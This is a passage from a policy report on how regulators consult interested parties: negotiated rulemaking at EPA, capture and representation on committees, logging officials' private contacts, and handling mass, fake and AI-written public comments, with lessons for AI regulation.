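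The costs of taking part were very uneven. State governments spent an average of $2,260 on research for a negotiation, while big businesses spent $432,000. A few very large budgets accounted for most of this gap. The median participant spent nothing on research, and the differences between types of participant were not statistically significant. The share of resources each group committed may be more informative. Environmental groups put about half of their resources into a negotiation, and states put in 12%. Even so, 78% of negotiators thought the benefits of taking part had outweighed the costs.

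Freeman and Langbein call the higher ratings a "legitimacy benefit", using legitimacy to mean acceptance by participants. They argue that this benefit matters more than speed or lawsuits, and that it came partly from the process, because it remained when Kerwin and Langbein controlled for how much people liked the result.

This last claim is weaker than it looks. The raw gap in ratings between the two procedures is 1.8 points. In Kerwin and Langbein's regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, people rated the process higher if the rule benefited their organisation or seemed efficient. Negotiators thought better of their rules on both counts, and the regression's figures imply that this accounts for about 1.2 of the 1.8 points.

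Yet negotiation's advantage in the regression is 2.5 points, which is more than the raw gap. The main reason is an adjustment for messiness, which Kerwin and Langbein measured by counting the issues and opposing sides that people mentioned. Messier rulemakings got lower ratings and negotiated ones were messier, so the adjustment increases negotiation's estimated advantage. That would be fair if EPA had picked messier subjects to negotiate, as the researchers thought. But they had tried to match the two sets of rules on complexity, so some of the messiness may have come from negotiating with all the sides together. That part would be a drawback of negotiation, and the regression should not remove it.

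There is good evidence that people who negotiated a rule were happier than people who sent in comments, but it is less clear how much of this came from the negotiating and how much from getting a rule they liked. Coglianese suggested a third explanation, that people who have spent months on something persuade themselves it was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein reply that 95% of negotiators found something to dislike, and that the acceptance is real whatever its cause. The second point holds if the agency only wants cooperation from the companies in the room, but not if it offers their satisfaction as evidence that the rule is good.

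### Did anyone have too much influence?

Participants might have been satisfied because they had captured the agency, so Kerwin and Langbein also asked whether any party had had disproportionate influence. Freeman and Langbein report the answers inconsistently. In their account of the first phase, 27% of negotiators said yes and another 48% said that somebody had participated too much but without extra influence. In their comparison with conventional rules, the two percentages are swapped.

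The higher figure is almost certainly right. The 1993 report behind the first account is unpublished, but the text of the comparison, a table and a footnote all give 48% as the share who saw undue influence. According to the footnote, the two procedures look alike if people whose only complaint was too much participation are grouped with those who saw no problem. The grouped shares are close if 48% is correct (52% for negotiated rules and 56% for conventional ones), but not if the true figure is 27% (73% and 56%).

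Nearly half of the negotiators thought that somebody had too much influence, compared with 44% in conventional rulemaking. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiating did not add to capture, but the sample is too small to support that very firmly. Only 39 people answered the question about conventional rules, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 points lower under negotiation to 22 points higher.

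They also argue that no hidden player controlled the negotiations, because people disagreed about who was too powerful. Business got 27% of the mentions, EPA 25% and environmental groups 17%. But these are totals across eight negotiations, and each one may have had its own dominant party. In the gasoline talks, 36% named the regulated businesses, and in the asbestos talks, 36% named school staff and others whom the rule protected.

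One result supports their case. People who saw undue influence in a conventional rulemaking mostly found it in the content of the rule, whereas most negotiators found it only in the process, often because somebody talked a lot. But only 15 people answered this question about conventional rules. Participants are also poor judges of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because their definition depends on whether the public lost, and a committee can happily agree on something that harms people outside it.

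### Everyone gains, but some gain more

In the same interviews, 41% of environmental representatives and 33% of small businesses said they had had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% for general business and 4% for state governments. Freeman and Langbein wrote that conventional rulemaking showed the same disparity, citing an unpublished April 2000 draft by Langbein.

The article that grew out of that draft is less reassuring. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, compared how much EPA responded to the parties under its two procedures, and how equally. She found inequality under both and concluded that negotiated rules may have more unequal outcomes. She also found that negotiation appeared more responsive, whereas the earlier article had judged the two about the same.

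These findings are compatible with the legitimacy benefit. Suppose a company and a consumer group each make ten requests about a rule. After notice and comment, the agency grants three of the company's and one of the group's. If they negotiate instead, the company gets seven and the group gets two. The agency has been more responsive to both, so both will probably rate negotiation more highly, but the gap between them has grown from two requests to five.

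Something like this is plausible because negotiation creates gains by letting people trade, and the parties with the best information and the most staff are well placed to claim the larger share. Whether it amounts to capture depends on what the extra requests were. The public may have gained too if the company's seven requests were sensible corrections. But if they were exemptions, the consumer group approved a weaker rule in return for one more concession, and the agency can still truthfully report that all sides were satisfied.

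### The people nobody interviewed

Kerwin and Langbein measured satisfaction only among people who took part. Every negotiator they interviewed had been through EPA's convening process, which looks for people willing to bargain in good faith, who presumably like bargaining more than most. About 12% said they had to press EPA for a place, and the results leave out anyone who pressed for one and failed. Conventional rulemaking is open to anyone who can submit a written comment, so its participants may include people a convener would have turned away. Matching negotiated rules with similar conventional ones does not correct for these differences between participants.

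The negotiators' ratings are also a poor guide to whether anyone was left out. Those who thought someone was missing rated the process only about a quarter of a point lower than the others did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agency could leave out the people a rule will harm and still get good ratings from everyone present.

Freeman and Langbein anticipated this objection. They accepted that a process is not legitimate if outsiders think insiders gain at their expense, but doubted that this had happened. EPA had encouraged 65% of the negotiators to take part, compared with 33% of the conventional participants. Fewer negotiators than conventional participants thought somebody was missing, though the difference could be due to chance. Freeman and Langbein also argued that people who stay away may be content, and that politicians who want to be re-elected have reason to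 protect people who are not organised. They suspected that outsiders rely partly on insiders' opinions of a process, but knew of no study that had tested whether insiders and outsiders disagreed.

That answer was reasonable in 2000, but not strong. Some people who don't take part are content, but the tank-truck operators were not. Politicians respond to voters who notice a rule, but few voters notice its details. A footnote in the same article cites social psychologists who found that a fair procedure makes the result seem fairer only to the people who took part in it. If that is generally true, consultation makes rules seem more legitimate only to its participants.

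Freeman and Langbein summarise deeper objections from the legal scholar William Funk. He studied the wood-stove negotiation and argued in 1987 that the rule the committee agreed on was illegal. Ten years later he argued more generally that bargaining puts agreement ahead of the law, the facts and the public interest. If everyone on the committee likes a provision, no member has a reason to point out that the statute does not allow it, and members typically promise not to sue. Defenders reply that courts review negotiated rules as strictly as any others and that EPA quite often departed from what its committees agreed. Both points are true, but a court can act only if somebody outside the agreement knows about the problem and can afford to bring a case.

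Susan Rose-Ackerman objected in 1994 that a committee contains only interests with organised advocates, so its agreement is not enough to make a rule democratic, even when the committee includes environmental and citizens' groups. She also thought that negotiation does not help the parties acquire technical information, but she seems to have been wrong about this. Technical matters made up 21% of what negotiators said they had learned, compared with 4% for participants in the conventional process.

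Her argument is stronger on representation, and Freeman and Langbein largely concede it. They found that the committees consistently had no one representing the ordinary consumer or voter, unless the agency itself counts. They suggest adding an economist or policy analyst who could estimate what the typical person would pay for a cleaner environment. Such an estimate would be much harder to make for AI rules, since few people know what they would pay to make a rare but serious accident slightly less likely. Agencies could also pay groups to speak for diffuse interests or give seats to randomly chosen citizens.

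Judges have had similar doubts. In a 1996 student-loan case, a federal appeals court described negotiated rulemaking as "the final confirmation of the 'capture' theory of administrative regulation". A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, quotes the line with approval but adds that regulated firms have captured notice and comment too, so we may have to choose between two kinds of capture. That is the right comparison for an official to make, because a committee with a few badly outnumbered critics may still be better than a docket that only companies have the staff to read.

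### How outsiders judge the guest list

Researchers have since begun to ask outsiders directly. In the Belgian experiment on plastic packaging, citizens preferred the mixed committee (0.51) even to one made up only of citizens' groups (0.42), so they seem to have wanted balance and not just a win for their own side.

Beyers and Arras also showed the five newspaper articles to 228 heads of Belgian companies in industries that the ban would affect, such as food processing, packaging and restaurants. The company heads rated the procedure at 0.25 when the agency had consulted nobody, 0.30 for a committee of citizens' groups, 0.35 for a business-only committee, 0.39 for an open consultation and 0.44 for the mixed committee. The difference between the mixed and business-only committees could be due to chance, and only 4.4% of the companies invited took part. Still, the results don't suggest that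 an agency loses industry's respect by including industry's critics on a committee. As with the citizens, the procedure made no difference to what the company heads thought of the ban.

In a pilot for this experiment, some people read an article that did not mention consultation, and many of them complained that they could not judge the procedure. The final baseline article therefore told readers outright that neither business nor consumer groups had been involved. Few real agencies announce that they have consulted nobody, so the benefit of consulting is probably smaller in practice than the experiment suggests.

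Rasmussen and Reher (2022) ran a larger test with 9,357 people in Britain, the United States and Germany, reported in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*. Participants read about parliamentary hearings on two proposals, tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and limits on sugar in drinks. The researchers randomly varied who had been invited, what parliament decided, which groups agreed with the decision and what most of the public wanted. Participants then rated how fair and democratic the process was on a five-point scale.

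Hearings with equal numbers of business and campaign groups were rated highest. Ratings were 0.33 points lower when campaign groups outnumbered business, 0.49 lower when business outnumbered campaign groups, and 0.95 lower when parliament had invited neither. A lopsided hearing was still better than none, whereas the Belgian citizens saw no benefit in a business-only committee. This is probably because the lopsided hearings in this experiment still gave the other side some seats. Outsiders seem to value the presence of a few critics, even when business has more seats.

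The penalty for too many business groups was larger among people who saw business as much richer than campaign groups, or much less representative of society. People who saw the two as similar hardly cared which had more seats. The penalty also grew to about 0.63 when the decision pleased only business. Siding with the under-invited groups did not reliably make up for an unbalanced hearing, so people apparently care about who was heard as well as who won.

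People also care about getting their own way. Moving from strong opposition to strong support for the decision raised a person's rating of the process by about 0.65 points, more than unequal seats lowered it. So some of the approval that surveys record for a procedure is approval of the outcome, as it was for EPA's negotiators.

The participants in these experiments were members of the public who had just read a short description. Organised groups without a seat are probably more suspicious. Van Heerebeek and Bursens, in *A Double-Edged Sword?*, expect campaign groups to distrust close cooperation between regulators and firms, especially where a regulation sets goals and lets companies work out how to meet them, as much AI regulation does. They plan to test this prediction with Belgian survey data.

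### Seats in an AI consultation

Who should take part in consultations on AI rules is still a mostly open question. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as an audience's judgment that somebody is using power rightfully, so approval from developers who helped write a rule cannot make it legitimate. The paper offers no experimental evidence for its argument. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia and argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens, but it does not test how people react to different participants.

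The largest recent experiment on AI rules is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations. People chose a regulation 12 percentage points more often when it put safety ahead of innovation. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology firms, but only by about three points. They had no clear preference on AI in the workplace, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation. The study did not vary whom the government consulted, so the best evidence about who should take part still comes from studies about plastic packaging, hybrid cars and soft drinks.

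In a side result of the same study, highly educated, high-income people in professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than everyone else did, although they were more supportive of government authority. Committees consist largely of such people. Even a committee with no developers might therefore settle for less safety than the public wants, and its members might not notice because they would mostly agree with each other.

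Balance is also hard to measure by counting seats. Outsiders in the experiments judged a hearing by how many seats went to business and how many to campaign groups. In EPA's negotiations, though, business representatives clashed with almost every other type of participant at some point, and often with each other. In the incident-reporting example, a bank that relies on an AI model would want the developer to report failures quickly, and it could afford engineers to check the details. It may oppose a weak rule more effectively than a small charity would, but a member of the public would see it as just another company.

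The official should therefore count the seats twice, once by who would gain from a weak rule and once by how a newspaper would describe the members. If the two counts conflict, the first matters more, because a balanced list does little good when nobody on it can spot a loophole. The official can usually improve the second count by adding campaign groups that have the staff to follow the subgroups. It would also help to publish the name of every refused applicant, with the member who is supposed to represent its interest, so that the applicant can dispute or confirm this while there is still time to change the list.

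## Recording private contact with officials

An agency can appoint a balanced committee and still spend most of the week on the phone with one side. American lawyers use the term "ex parte contact" for private communication between an official and an interested party outside the public procedure. It is usually legal and often useful, since people will say things in a phone call that they would not put in a written comment. But other parties can't correct a claim they haven't heard, and a company without a seat on the committee may have better access to officials than a charity that has one.

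### Where the record stops

In the United States, officials' duty to record private contact about a rule depends mostly on whether the agency has published its proposal. In a 1977 case between Home Box Office and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a federal appeals court held that once an agency has published a proposed rule, its officials should avoid private contact about it and put any that occurs in the public file. Agencies generally do not have to file what they hear before then. A company that sends officials its own draft of a rule a month before the proposal is published may leave no public record.

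Other court decisions make this early period the best time to lobby. An agency that changes its proposal too much has to take comments again, so officials try to settle the difficult points before publishing it. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found that EPA spent nearly four years, on average, developing a proposal for limits on toxic air pollution, and then about a year and a half finishing the rule. More than two-thirds of the time passed before the duty to record began. Continuous consultation adds contact in these early stages, and again after adoption, when the duty has lapsed.

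The best evidence that early contact changes rules comes from Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012). She argues that officials drafting a proposal lack technical data and political information, such as who will fight the rule and how hard. Lobbyists can supply both in private conversations and return later to address an official's doubts. Yackee followed 133 interested parties through 19 rules at seven federal transport agencies, using government documents and a telephone survey. She found that private contact sometimes influenced what the agencies proposed, even after accounting for more public forms of participation.

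All 19 rules began with an advance notice asking for views, which most rules do not. The agencies she studied were therefore hearing from the public unusually early, and private contact may matter more when agencies hear from the public later. She also found suggestive evidence that lobbying helped get some rules withdrawn. This kind of influence is very hard to trace, because a rule that officials drop before announcing it may never have a docket.

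### Counting contacts at EPA

Wagner, Barnes and Peters could count early contacts because EPA had kept a record that the law did not require. In 1983 its head, William Ruckelshaus, promised that the agency would operate "in a fishbowl". He told staff to record in the rulemaking docket every written communication from outsiders and any conversation that influenced a decision. Lisa Jackson, a later head of EPA, repeated the promise (Murphy 2012, *Enhancing the Role of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency*).

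The researchers studied 90 rules that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009, nearly all of its rules on toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building and coke ovens. They chose EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting capture. Law students went through the index of each docket and sorted every letter, call and meeting by date and by who made the contact.

| EPA's 90 air-toxics rules | Industry | Public-interest groups | Ratio |
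|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, per rule | 84 | 0.7 | 120 to 1 |
| Written comments on the proposal, per rule | 35 | 2.4 | 15 to 1 |
| Petitions and lawsuits after the final rule, in total | 9 | 4 | 2 to 1 |

The figure of 120 is the number of contacts by regulated firms for each contact by public-interest groups (84 divided by 0.7). Over all 90 rules, this comes to about 7,560 industry contacts and 63 from public-interest groups. Wagner and colleagues write that industry had "at least 170 times" as many, which their averages don't support. The 170 may come from adding industry's average of 84 informal contacts per rule to its average of 86 formal exchanges, in which firms answered EPA's requests for information.

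The imbalance shrinks as the procedure becomes more public, but this is partly because of what the researchers could count. After the final rule, they had to rely on formal petitions and lawsuits, so any later private bargaining is missing from their data.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio is very sensitive to small changes because there were so few public-interest contacts. One more per rule would have cut it from 120 to 49. It also depends on what counts as a contact. About a third of industry's informal contacts were calls or meetings, roughly 28 per rule, while about two-thirds of the public-interest contacts were meetings, a little under 0.5 per rule. Counting only calls and meetings, the ratio is about 60 to 1.

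State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule, and adding them to the public-interest side brings the ratio below 9 to 1. This overstates public-interest contact because the states often disagreed with one another, although those that took a clear side mostly wanted stricter rules. Contact looks unbalanced in all these versions, but an official who quotes a ratio should state who is counted on each side.

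The ratio also does not show that industry got the limits it wanted. The Clean Air Act required EPA to base its limits on the best-performing plants in each industry, and the companies knew most about those plants. EPA started more than a third of the informal correspondence, so some of the 84 contacts were officials seeking information. The researchers could not compare the proposals with what EPA had wanted before it spoke to industry, because no such draft was available.

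A count of contacts can understate influence. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months writing a complete regulation, with its justification and technical data. His company gave the 300-page document to EPA before the agency had really started on the rule, and he recalled, "It had a tremendous impact." A contact log would record this as one entry, the same as a phone call to arrange a meeting.

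Public-interest groups were active in court. EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court deadlines, and environmental groups probably brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those deadlines, though the researchers had not yet confirmed this. Suing over a missed deadline costs little and nearly always works. It may also have backfired a little, because an agency in a hurry has to rely more on the companies that already have the data.

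### Three agencies and their records

EPA's air rules are only one programme, and other agencies consult differently. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) compared 125 rules: 38 from EPA that required companies to test chemicals, 39 on workplace safety from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and 48 on broadcasting from the FCC.

For the average EPA testing rule, the docket listed 28 contacts before the proposal, eight comments on it, and another 15 contacts between the comments and the final rule. In the cases the researchers studied closely, officials had largely negotiated the proposal with industry. The main environmental group involved broadly accepted this approach, but it sued because EPA had not published a negotiated proposal for comment. The court agreed with the group on that point, but also thought that talking to companies was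 better than "blind, often impractical, bureaucratic blundering".

Public-interest groups took no part at any stage in 31 of the 38 rules. An average can hide this, because a few rules with an active group offset many with none. Companies and trade associations made up 68% of the participants before these proposals and public-interest groups 4%, a ratio of about 17 to 1, which looks much more balanced than 120 to 1. An agency should therefore report both counts for each rule, especially when one is zero and no ratio can be calculated.

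EPA then rejected more than twice as many comments on these rules as it accepted, although nearly all the comments came from industry. Officials may have been resisting the companies, or the companies may already have won what mattered to them and been asking for extras. Wagner, West and colleagues could not tell which, because nobody had recorded how the proposals changed during the private talks.

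A docket that records little early contact can be misleading, as OSHA's was. Only about a fifth of the participation OSHA recorded took place before the proposal, and most of that was an exchange of studies and background documents. But while OSHA worked on a formaldehyde rule in the 1980s, a senior official met every month with a lawyer for the industry's trade association. OSHA staff also held a series of technical meetings with the association's employees and consultants. Unions asked several times for a meeting and got no reply. None of the industry meetings appears in the docket, and we know about them largely because the trade press reported them. A contact ratio calculated from OSHA's records would have made it look better than EPA, which logged its contacts more honestly.

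After the proposal, however, OSHA is very open. It holds hearings at which companies, unions and officials can question each other's witnesses, then accepts replies. These hearings are probably the most thorough way to test a claim that a company first made in private. They are also extremely slow. The asbestos hearing record ran to about 55,000 pages, and OSHA can take years to finish a rule.

### How the FCC handles private contact

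The FCC falls between these two. Its staff and commissioners may talk privately with interested parties about a rule, but once a proceeding has a docket number, each contact is supposed to go on the public record. The FCC also invites replies, so a satellite company can respond to what a broadcaster has told the agency. About 53% of participation in its dockets took place after the comment period, some through formal replies and much through private contact.

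This arrangement suits the FCC because businesses often disagree about its rules. A broadcaster has good reason to read the notes of what a satellite company told the commissioners and to object the same week. Where all the companies agree and the public-interest groups are overstretched, such notes might go unread.

Private contact can also help the smaller side. Private meetings with officials helped supporters of low-power FM radio, mostly small community stations, persuade the FCC to let the stations use more frequencies, despite opposition from established broadcasters. A ban on such meetings would have hurt these supporters more than the broadcasters, who could afford to make their case in other ways.

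The FCC's rules have weaknesses too. Outsiders told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that notes of meetings were sometimes vague and arrived at the last minute. The duty to record contacts also begins only when the FCC assigns a docket number, and the FCC does not clearly say when it has to do so. Publishing open questions early solves part of this problem. But only 390 of 3,408 rules between 1990 and 2007 came with the text of a proposal, which left commenters with little to criticise. People who could keep meeting officials had the advantage as the FCC neared a decision.

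### Review by the White House

Even if an agency logs every private contact, OIRA can change the draft rule during White House review, and companies can lobby there too. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. They found that rules were more likely to change when interest groups had lobbied, particularly when only business groups had, but found no such pattern when only public-interest groups had.

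This is a correlation, so businesses may be concentrating on rules that the White House already wants to change. They may also succeed when they lobby alone because nobody contradicts them. Haeder and Yackee expected lobbying to work best when the groups agree, which is easiest when only one side takes part.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters cite a 2003 study by the legal scholar Steven Croley, which found that 56% of OIRA's meetings about rules were only with industry and 10% only with public-interest groups. In a survey they also cite, 97% of the EPA officials who responded said that the public could see little or nothing of the White House's involvement. However, among the air-toxics rules they studied, the changes EPA made after public comment favoured industry no more in economically significant rules, which OIRA reviews, than in the others. If OIRA did weaken those rules, it probably did so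 before EPA proposed them or in ways the researchers could not count.

### After the final rule

A company can sue over a final rule and keep negotiating with the agency, as the water suppliers did in the drinking-water case. Settlement talks are confidential and exempt from the ordinary rules on private contact. One trade association's lawyer said it filed some cases, which were automatically put on hold, just to reopen discussion with the agency. Wagner, Barnes and Peters describe a hazardous-waste rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, but only three parties went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won several points during the rulemaking but stayed out of the lawsuit, and the litigation undid some of those gains.

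EPA revised 63 of the 90 air-toxics rules. On average, each of the 63 was revised five times, with fewer than two of those revisions going through notice and comment. Many of the revisions were technical corrections, but about 13% had titles such as "stay" or "exemption", which suggests that they helped industry. For at least half of the revised rules, the researchers found no sign of a petition or lawsuit, so it isn't clear who asked for the changes.

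The courts did little to make up for this. *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (Wagner 2012) found that courts had reviewed only 8% of the 90 rules, or about seven. Public-interest groups won nearly all the cases they brought, which suggests other rules had problems too. But EPA ignored or narrowed most of the rulings and had not replaced most of the rules the courts had struck down. Groups that sent no comments usually cannot sue. Wagner thinks judicial review may even have helped industry on balance, since an agency has more reason to please a company that can afford to tie up its rule for years.

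### What to publish, and when

A contact log is the easiest remedy, since each entry takes only a few minutes. Wagner, Barnes and Peters suggest requiring agencies to record contacts before a rule is proposed and after it is final, which would cover the two largest gaps. Each entry could give the date, the people and their employers, who asked for the conversation, the part of the rule they discussed and any document that changed hands. The last two items matter most because they distinguish handing over a 300-page draft rule from a call about logistics.

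For an AI rule, the log should begin when officials start work on the subject and stay open after adoption. If the agency revises the rule every year, contact after one version also comes before the next, and a log kept only while a docket is open would miss the contact between dockets. The log should include workshops that only developers attend. It should also cover contractors' contacts, because at EPA contractors answered calls, attended meetings and in some cases seem to have talked to interest groups far more than the staff did.

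The agency should publish the log while it is still drafting the rule. Public-interest groups often do not know that a rule is under way, because nobody has asked them for data. Suppose an agency is drafting a duty to report AI incidents, and its log shows that four large developers have each discussed the definition of an incident with officials three times. A small firm that adapts their models, or a bank that relies on them, can then ask for a meeting while the definition is still open, instead of only being able to complain once the rule is final.

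A log does not record what anyone said, so some agencies will want to publish notes of each meeting as well. Notes let others correct false claims. If a developer tells officials that a safety test would take six months, an independent laboratory that runs it in two weeks can write in and say so. But publishing notes also makes people less candid. Private talk lets them admit weaknesses and try out compromises, and a developer is unlikely to describe a serious security flaw in notes that its competitors and attackers will read.

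The risk that recording contacts will discourage companies from talking to officials is easy to exaggerate. EPA told its staff to log contacts from 1983, and its dockets still show 84 informal contacts by companies per rule. Logging evidently did not frighten companies off, though some conversations may have gone unrecorded. Publishing what was said is more likely to make people cautious. One compromise is to log every contact within a few days but publish the detailed notes only with the proposal, so that everyone can answer them in their comments. The agency could remove trade secrets and security details, as long as it says what kind of information it left out and which duty that information affected.

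Once a rule has been proposed, something like the FCC's system seems best, with a few days for others to respond to each private meeting. Officials also need a cut-off date after which they hear nothing new, because otherwise the last visitor will always have an advantage. This adds perhaps a few weeks, far less than OSHA-style hearings would. Such hearings are probably worth the delay only for one or two disputed facts that the whole rule depends on.

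Publishing the notes is only useful if people read them and have time to reply, which small groups struggle to do. Before each new draft, an official can therefore go through the log one duty at a time and count the contacts on each side. If developers have had 12 conversations about a definition and the people a weak definition would harm have had none, the official should call someone who loses out when a report arrives late, such as a hospital that uses the model, and log that call too.

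## Weighing written comments

Once an agency publishes a proposal, anyone can write in, including people who never got a meeting. An official then has to remove duplicates, sort the remaining comments by argument, answer those arguments and show what changed. Some American rules now skip this stage. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how the administration has curtailed public comment over the past year, with tactics that involve all three branches of government.

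### Campaigns, copies and fakes

Many comments on a controversial rule are copies of a letter that a campaign group wrote and asked its supporters to send. Judge-Lord (2021), in *Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, calls a comment a mass comment if it shares much of its text with at least 99 others, or if one organisation uploads it in a batch of 100 or more. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments that 44 American agencies received between 2016 and 2026. The FCC received 30.6 million of these, about 25 million of them on its 2017 proposal to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest.

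Speakers on the Regulatory Transparency Project podcast *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking* put the total nearer 22 million and described some of the comments as fraudulent or computer-generated. Judge-Lord separates grassroots campaigns, which mobilise people who already care, from "astroturf" campaigns, which create a false appearance of support. Astroturf organisers may pay or mislead the people who write in, and the worst use the names of people who never agreed.

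Fake comments affect the rule itself less than one might expect from these numbers, because an agency has to decide on the evidence, not a head count. Repeating an argument a thousand times doesn't strengthen it, whether or not the senders are real. In the net neutrality proceeding, the FCC unusually cited particular comments by number, and the researcher Cassandra Handan-Nader traced about 1,200 links between comments and the FCC's replies. Spangher and colleagues found about nine times that many additional links, mostly where the FCC had answered an argument without naming who made it. Even together, these links involve only a tiny share of the 25 million comments.

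Fake comments also bury genuine ones and give politicians a false count to quote. Officials should check that a sender is real whenever the comment's value depends on it, as with a patient's account of what a diagnostic tool got wrong.

Software usually finds copies by comparing text. Tran and colleagues treated two comments on the same docket as duplicates if their text was more than 90% the same. In one pair, nearly identical letters objected to AI companies using creative work without permission, but one sender was a working artist and the other owned a small animation business. An official can answer the shared text once and still keep the sentences in which people describe their own situation.

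The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, argues that borrowed wording is no reason to dismiss a comment, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs. This is a fair argument for reading a form letter, but it does not justify counting the same letter 10,000 times.

Mass-comment campaigns don't seem to change much on their own. Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 of them on 22 EPA rules and found that changes in the rules matched the groups' detailed comments better than their form letters. Judge-Lord thinks this is the wrong comparison, because a group such as the Sierra Club sends both and uses the letters to add political weight to its lawyers' arguments. But *Policy Influence*, a chapter of the same work, reports little evidence that campaigns directly helped the coalitions behind them. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and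 campaigns do attract members. But the campaigners mostly come from public-interest groups, and those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

Even congressional support may carry little weight at some agencies. Kinnard (2026) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, responded more to well-argued comments from Congress than to comments from powerful members such as committee chairs.

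### AI-written comments

A campaign can now use language models to give every supporter a differently worded letter, which makes comparing the text of comments much less useful. Officials will have to compare the arguments instead.

Spangher and colleagues asked several models for feedback on 558 proposed rules and compared it with 13,824 comments that people had sent. Only about 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a person had made. The models' feedback sounded right, but its objections covered 78% to 99% of a rule's provisions, while people's covered 46%. One model opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% for people, and it almost never argued from experience.

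These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. They also weren't writing on behalf of a real person. Someone who gives a model the details of a real incident and asks for help with the wording will get a much more useful comment, and the official is no worse off for reading it.

A bigger worry is the volume of comments. Anyone can now use AI to write a plausible objection to every provision in a rule, and the agency has to read them all in case one is significant. An agency could ask each commenter to put the changes they most want on the first page. AI makes writing comments easier for small charities as well as for developers, but it doesn't give the charities access to developers' test results.

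### Sorting by argument

Sorting by argument groups comments that make the same point, whoever sent them. Eidelman and Grom (2019), in *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking*, built a scheme of 16 argument types from about 20,000 comments. One type covers requests to clarify a provision, and another covers requests for an exclusion from it. The distinction is useful because a company unsure whether a duty applies to it needs a different answer from one that wants to escape the duty.

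The headings used to sort comments can favour some commenters. Spangher and colleagues sorted claims by their main concern and found that 63% of industry's were about costs and 67% of law firms' were about legal authority. Individuals' claims were more scattered, with nearly 20% under "other", compared with 5% of industry's. An official who borrows headings from the agency's own cost analysis will therefore find industry's comments easy to file and may lose track of the rest. Spangher and colleagues think the pattern confirms Wagner's theory of information capture, but we would expect companies to write mostly about costs whether or not they control anything.

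At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments. This makes sense when 50,000 comments arrive, but a tool may miss some kinds of argument more than others. In the same experiment, the models' comments tended to agree most with those from government and industry and least with those from labour unions. The experiment tested writing comments, not summarising them, so it is only a reason to check whether the agencies' tools have a similar bias.

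Checking the tool takes little work. If it gets one comment in 20 wrong, an official who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The official should remove duplicates before drawing the 60, and ideally draw a separate 60 for each kind of sender, because a single sample could easily include no comments from unions.

### What commenters on AI rules cite

Tran and colleagues provide the best picture of the evidence in AI dockets. They searched the Federal Register and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies, all of which had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and another 582 that were unreadable files, extra attachments or copies, which left 2,664.

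1. They marked the citations in 101 comments by hand, to have something to test the software against.
2. They wrote separate prompts for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to find hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and to match each source with the sentence that cited it. About 82% of the citing sentences it returned were correct, and it found about 90% of the ones that people had marked.
3. They sorted the sources into research, law, government documents and websites, using simple rules where they could. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, looked up 2,714 sources that the rules could not place. The researchers kept the half it was confident about and coded the others by hand. They checked 623 of its answers and 620 were right.
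4. They compared the types of commenter at equal comment length, allowing for differences between organisations and between dockets.

The table also covers self-citation, meaning citations of research by the commenter's own organisation. Preprints are papers that researchers release before peer review.

| Type of commenter | Sources cited at equal length (business = 1) | Self-citations of research | Share of these that were preprints |
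|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 462 | 39% |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 179 | 49% |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 27 | 19% |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 7 | 29% |
| Businesses | 1 | 117 | 64% |

The 64% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because it is based on only 75 citations across 709 business comments. Preprints are normal in AI research and made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited. Once the researchers allowed for length and organisation, the shares did not differ reliably between types of commenter. When a developer or university cites its own preprint, officials should check whether anyone else has repeated the work.

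AI companies mostly cited websites, and civil society groups cited more than three times as much research as the companies did. These results weaken one account of information capture, in which companies flood the docket with technical papers that nobody else has time to answer.

These findings do not rule out information capture, though. Wagner's concern is volume, but the researchers compared comments at equal length and removed extra attachments, which would contain much of that volume. A company can also describe its private test results without citing anything. Trade associations cited more than three times as much law as individual firms did, so firms may be leaving the legal arguments to them.

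The figures also don't measure whose requests were adopted. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so the researchers had no final text to compare with the comments.

### Who gets the changes

Early studies of other rules found little evidence that industry had disproportionate influence. Tran and colleagues cite work by Marissa Golden in 1998 and by David Nixon and colleagues in 2002, the latter on comments to the SEC. But Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses' share of the comments increased.

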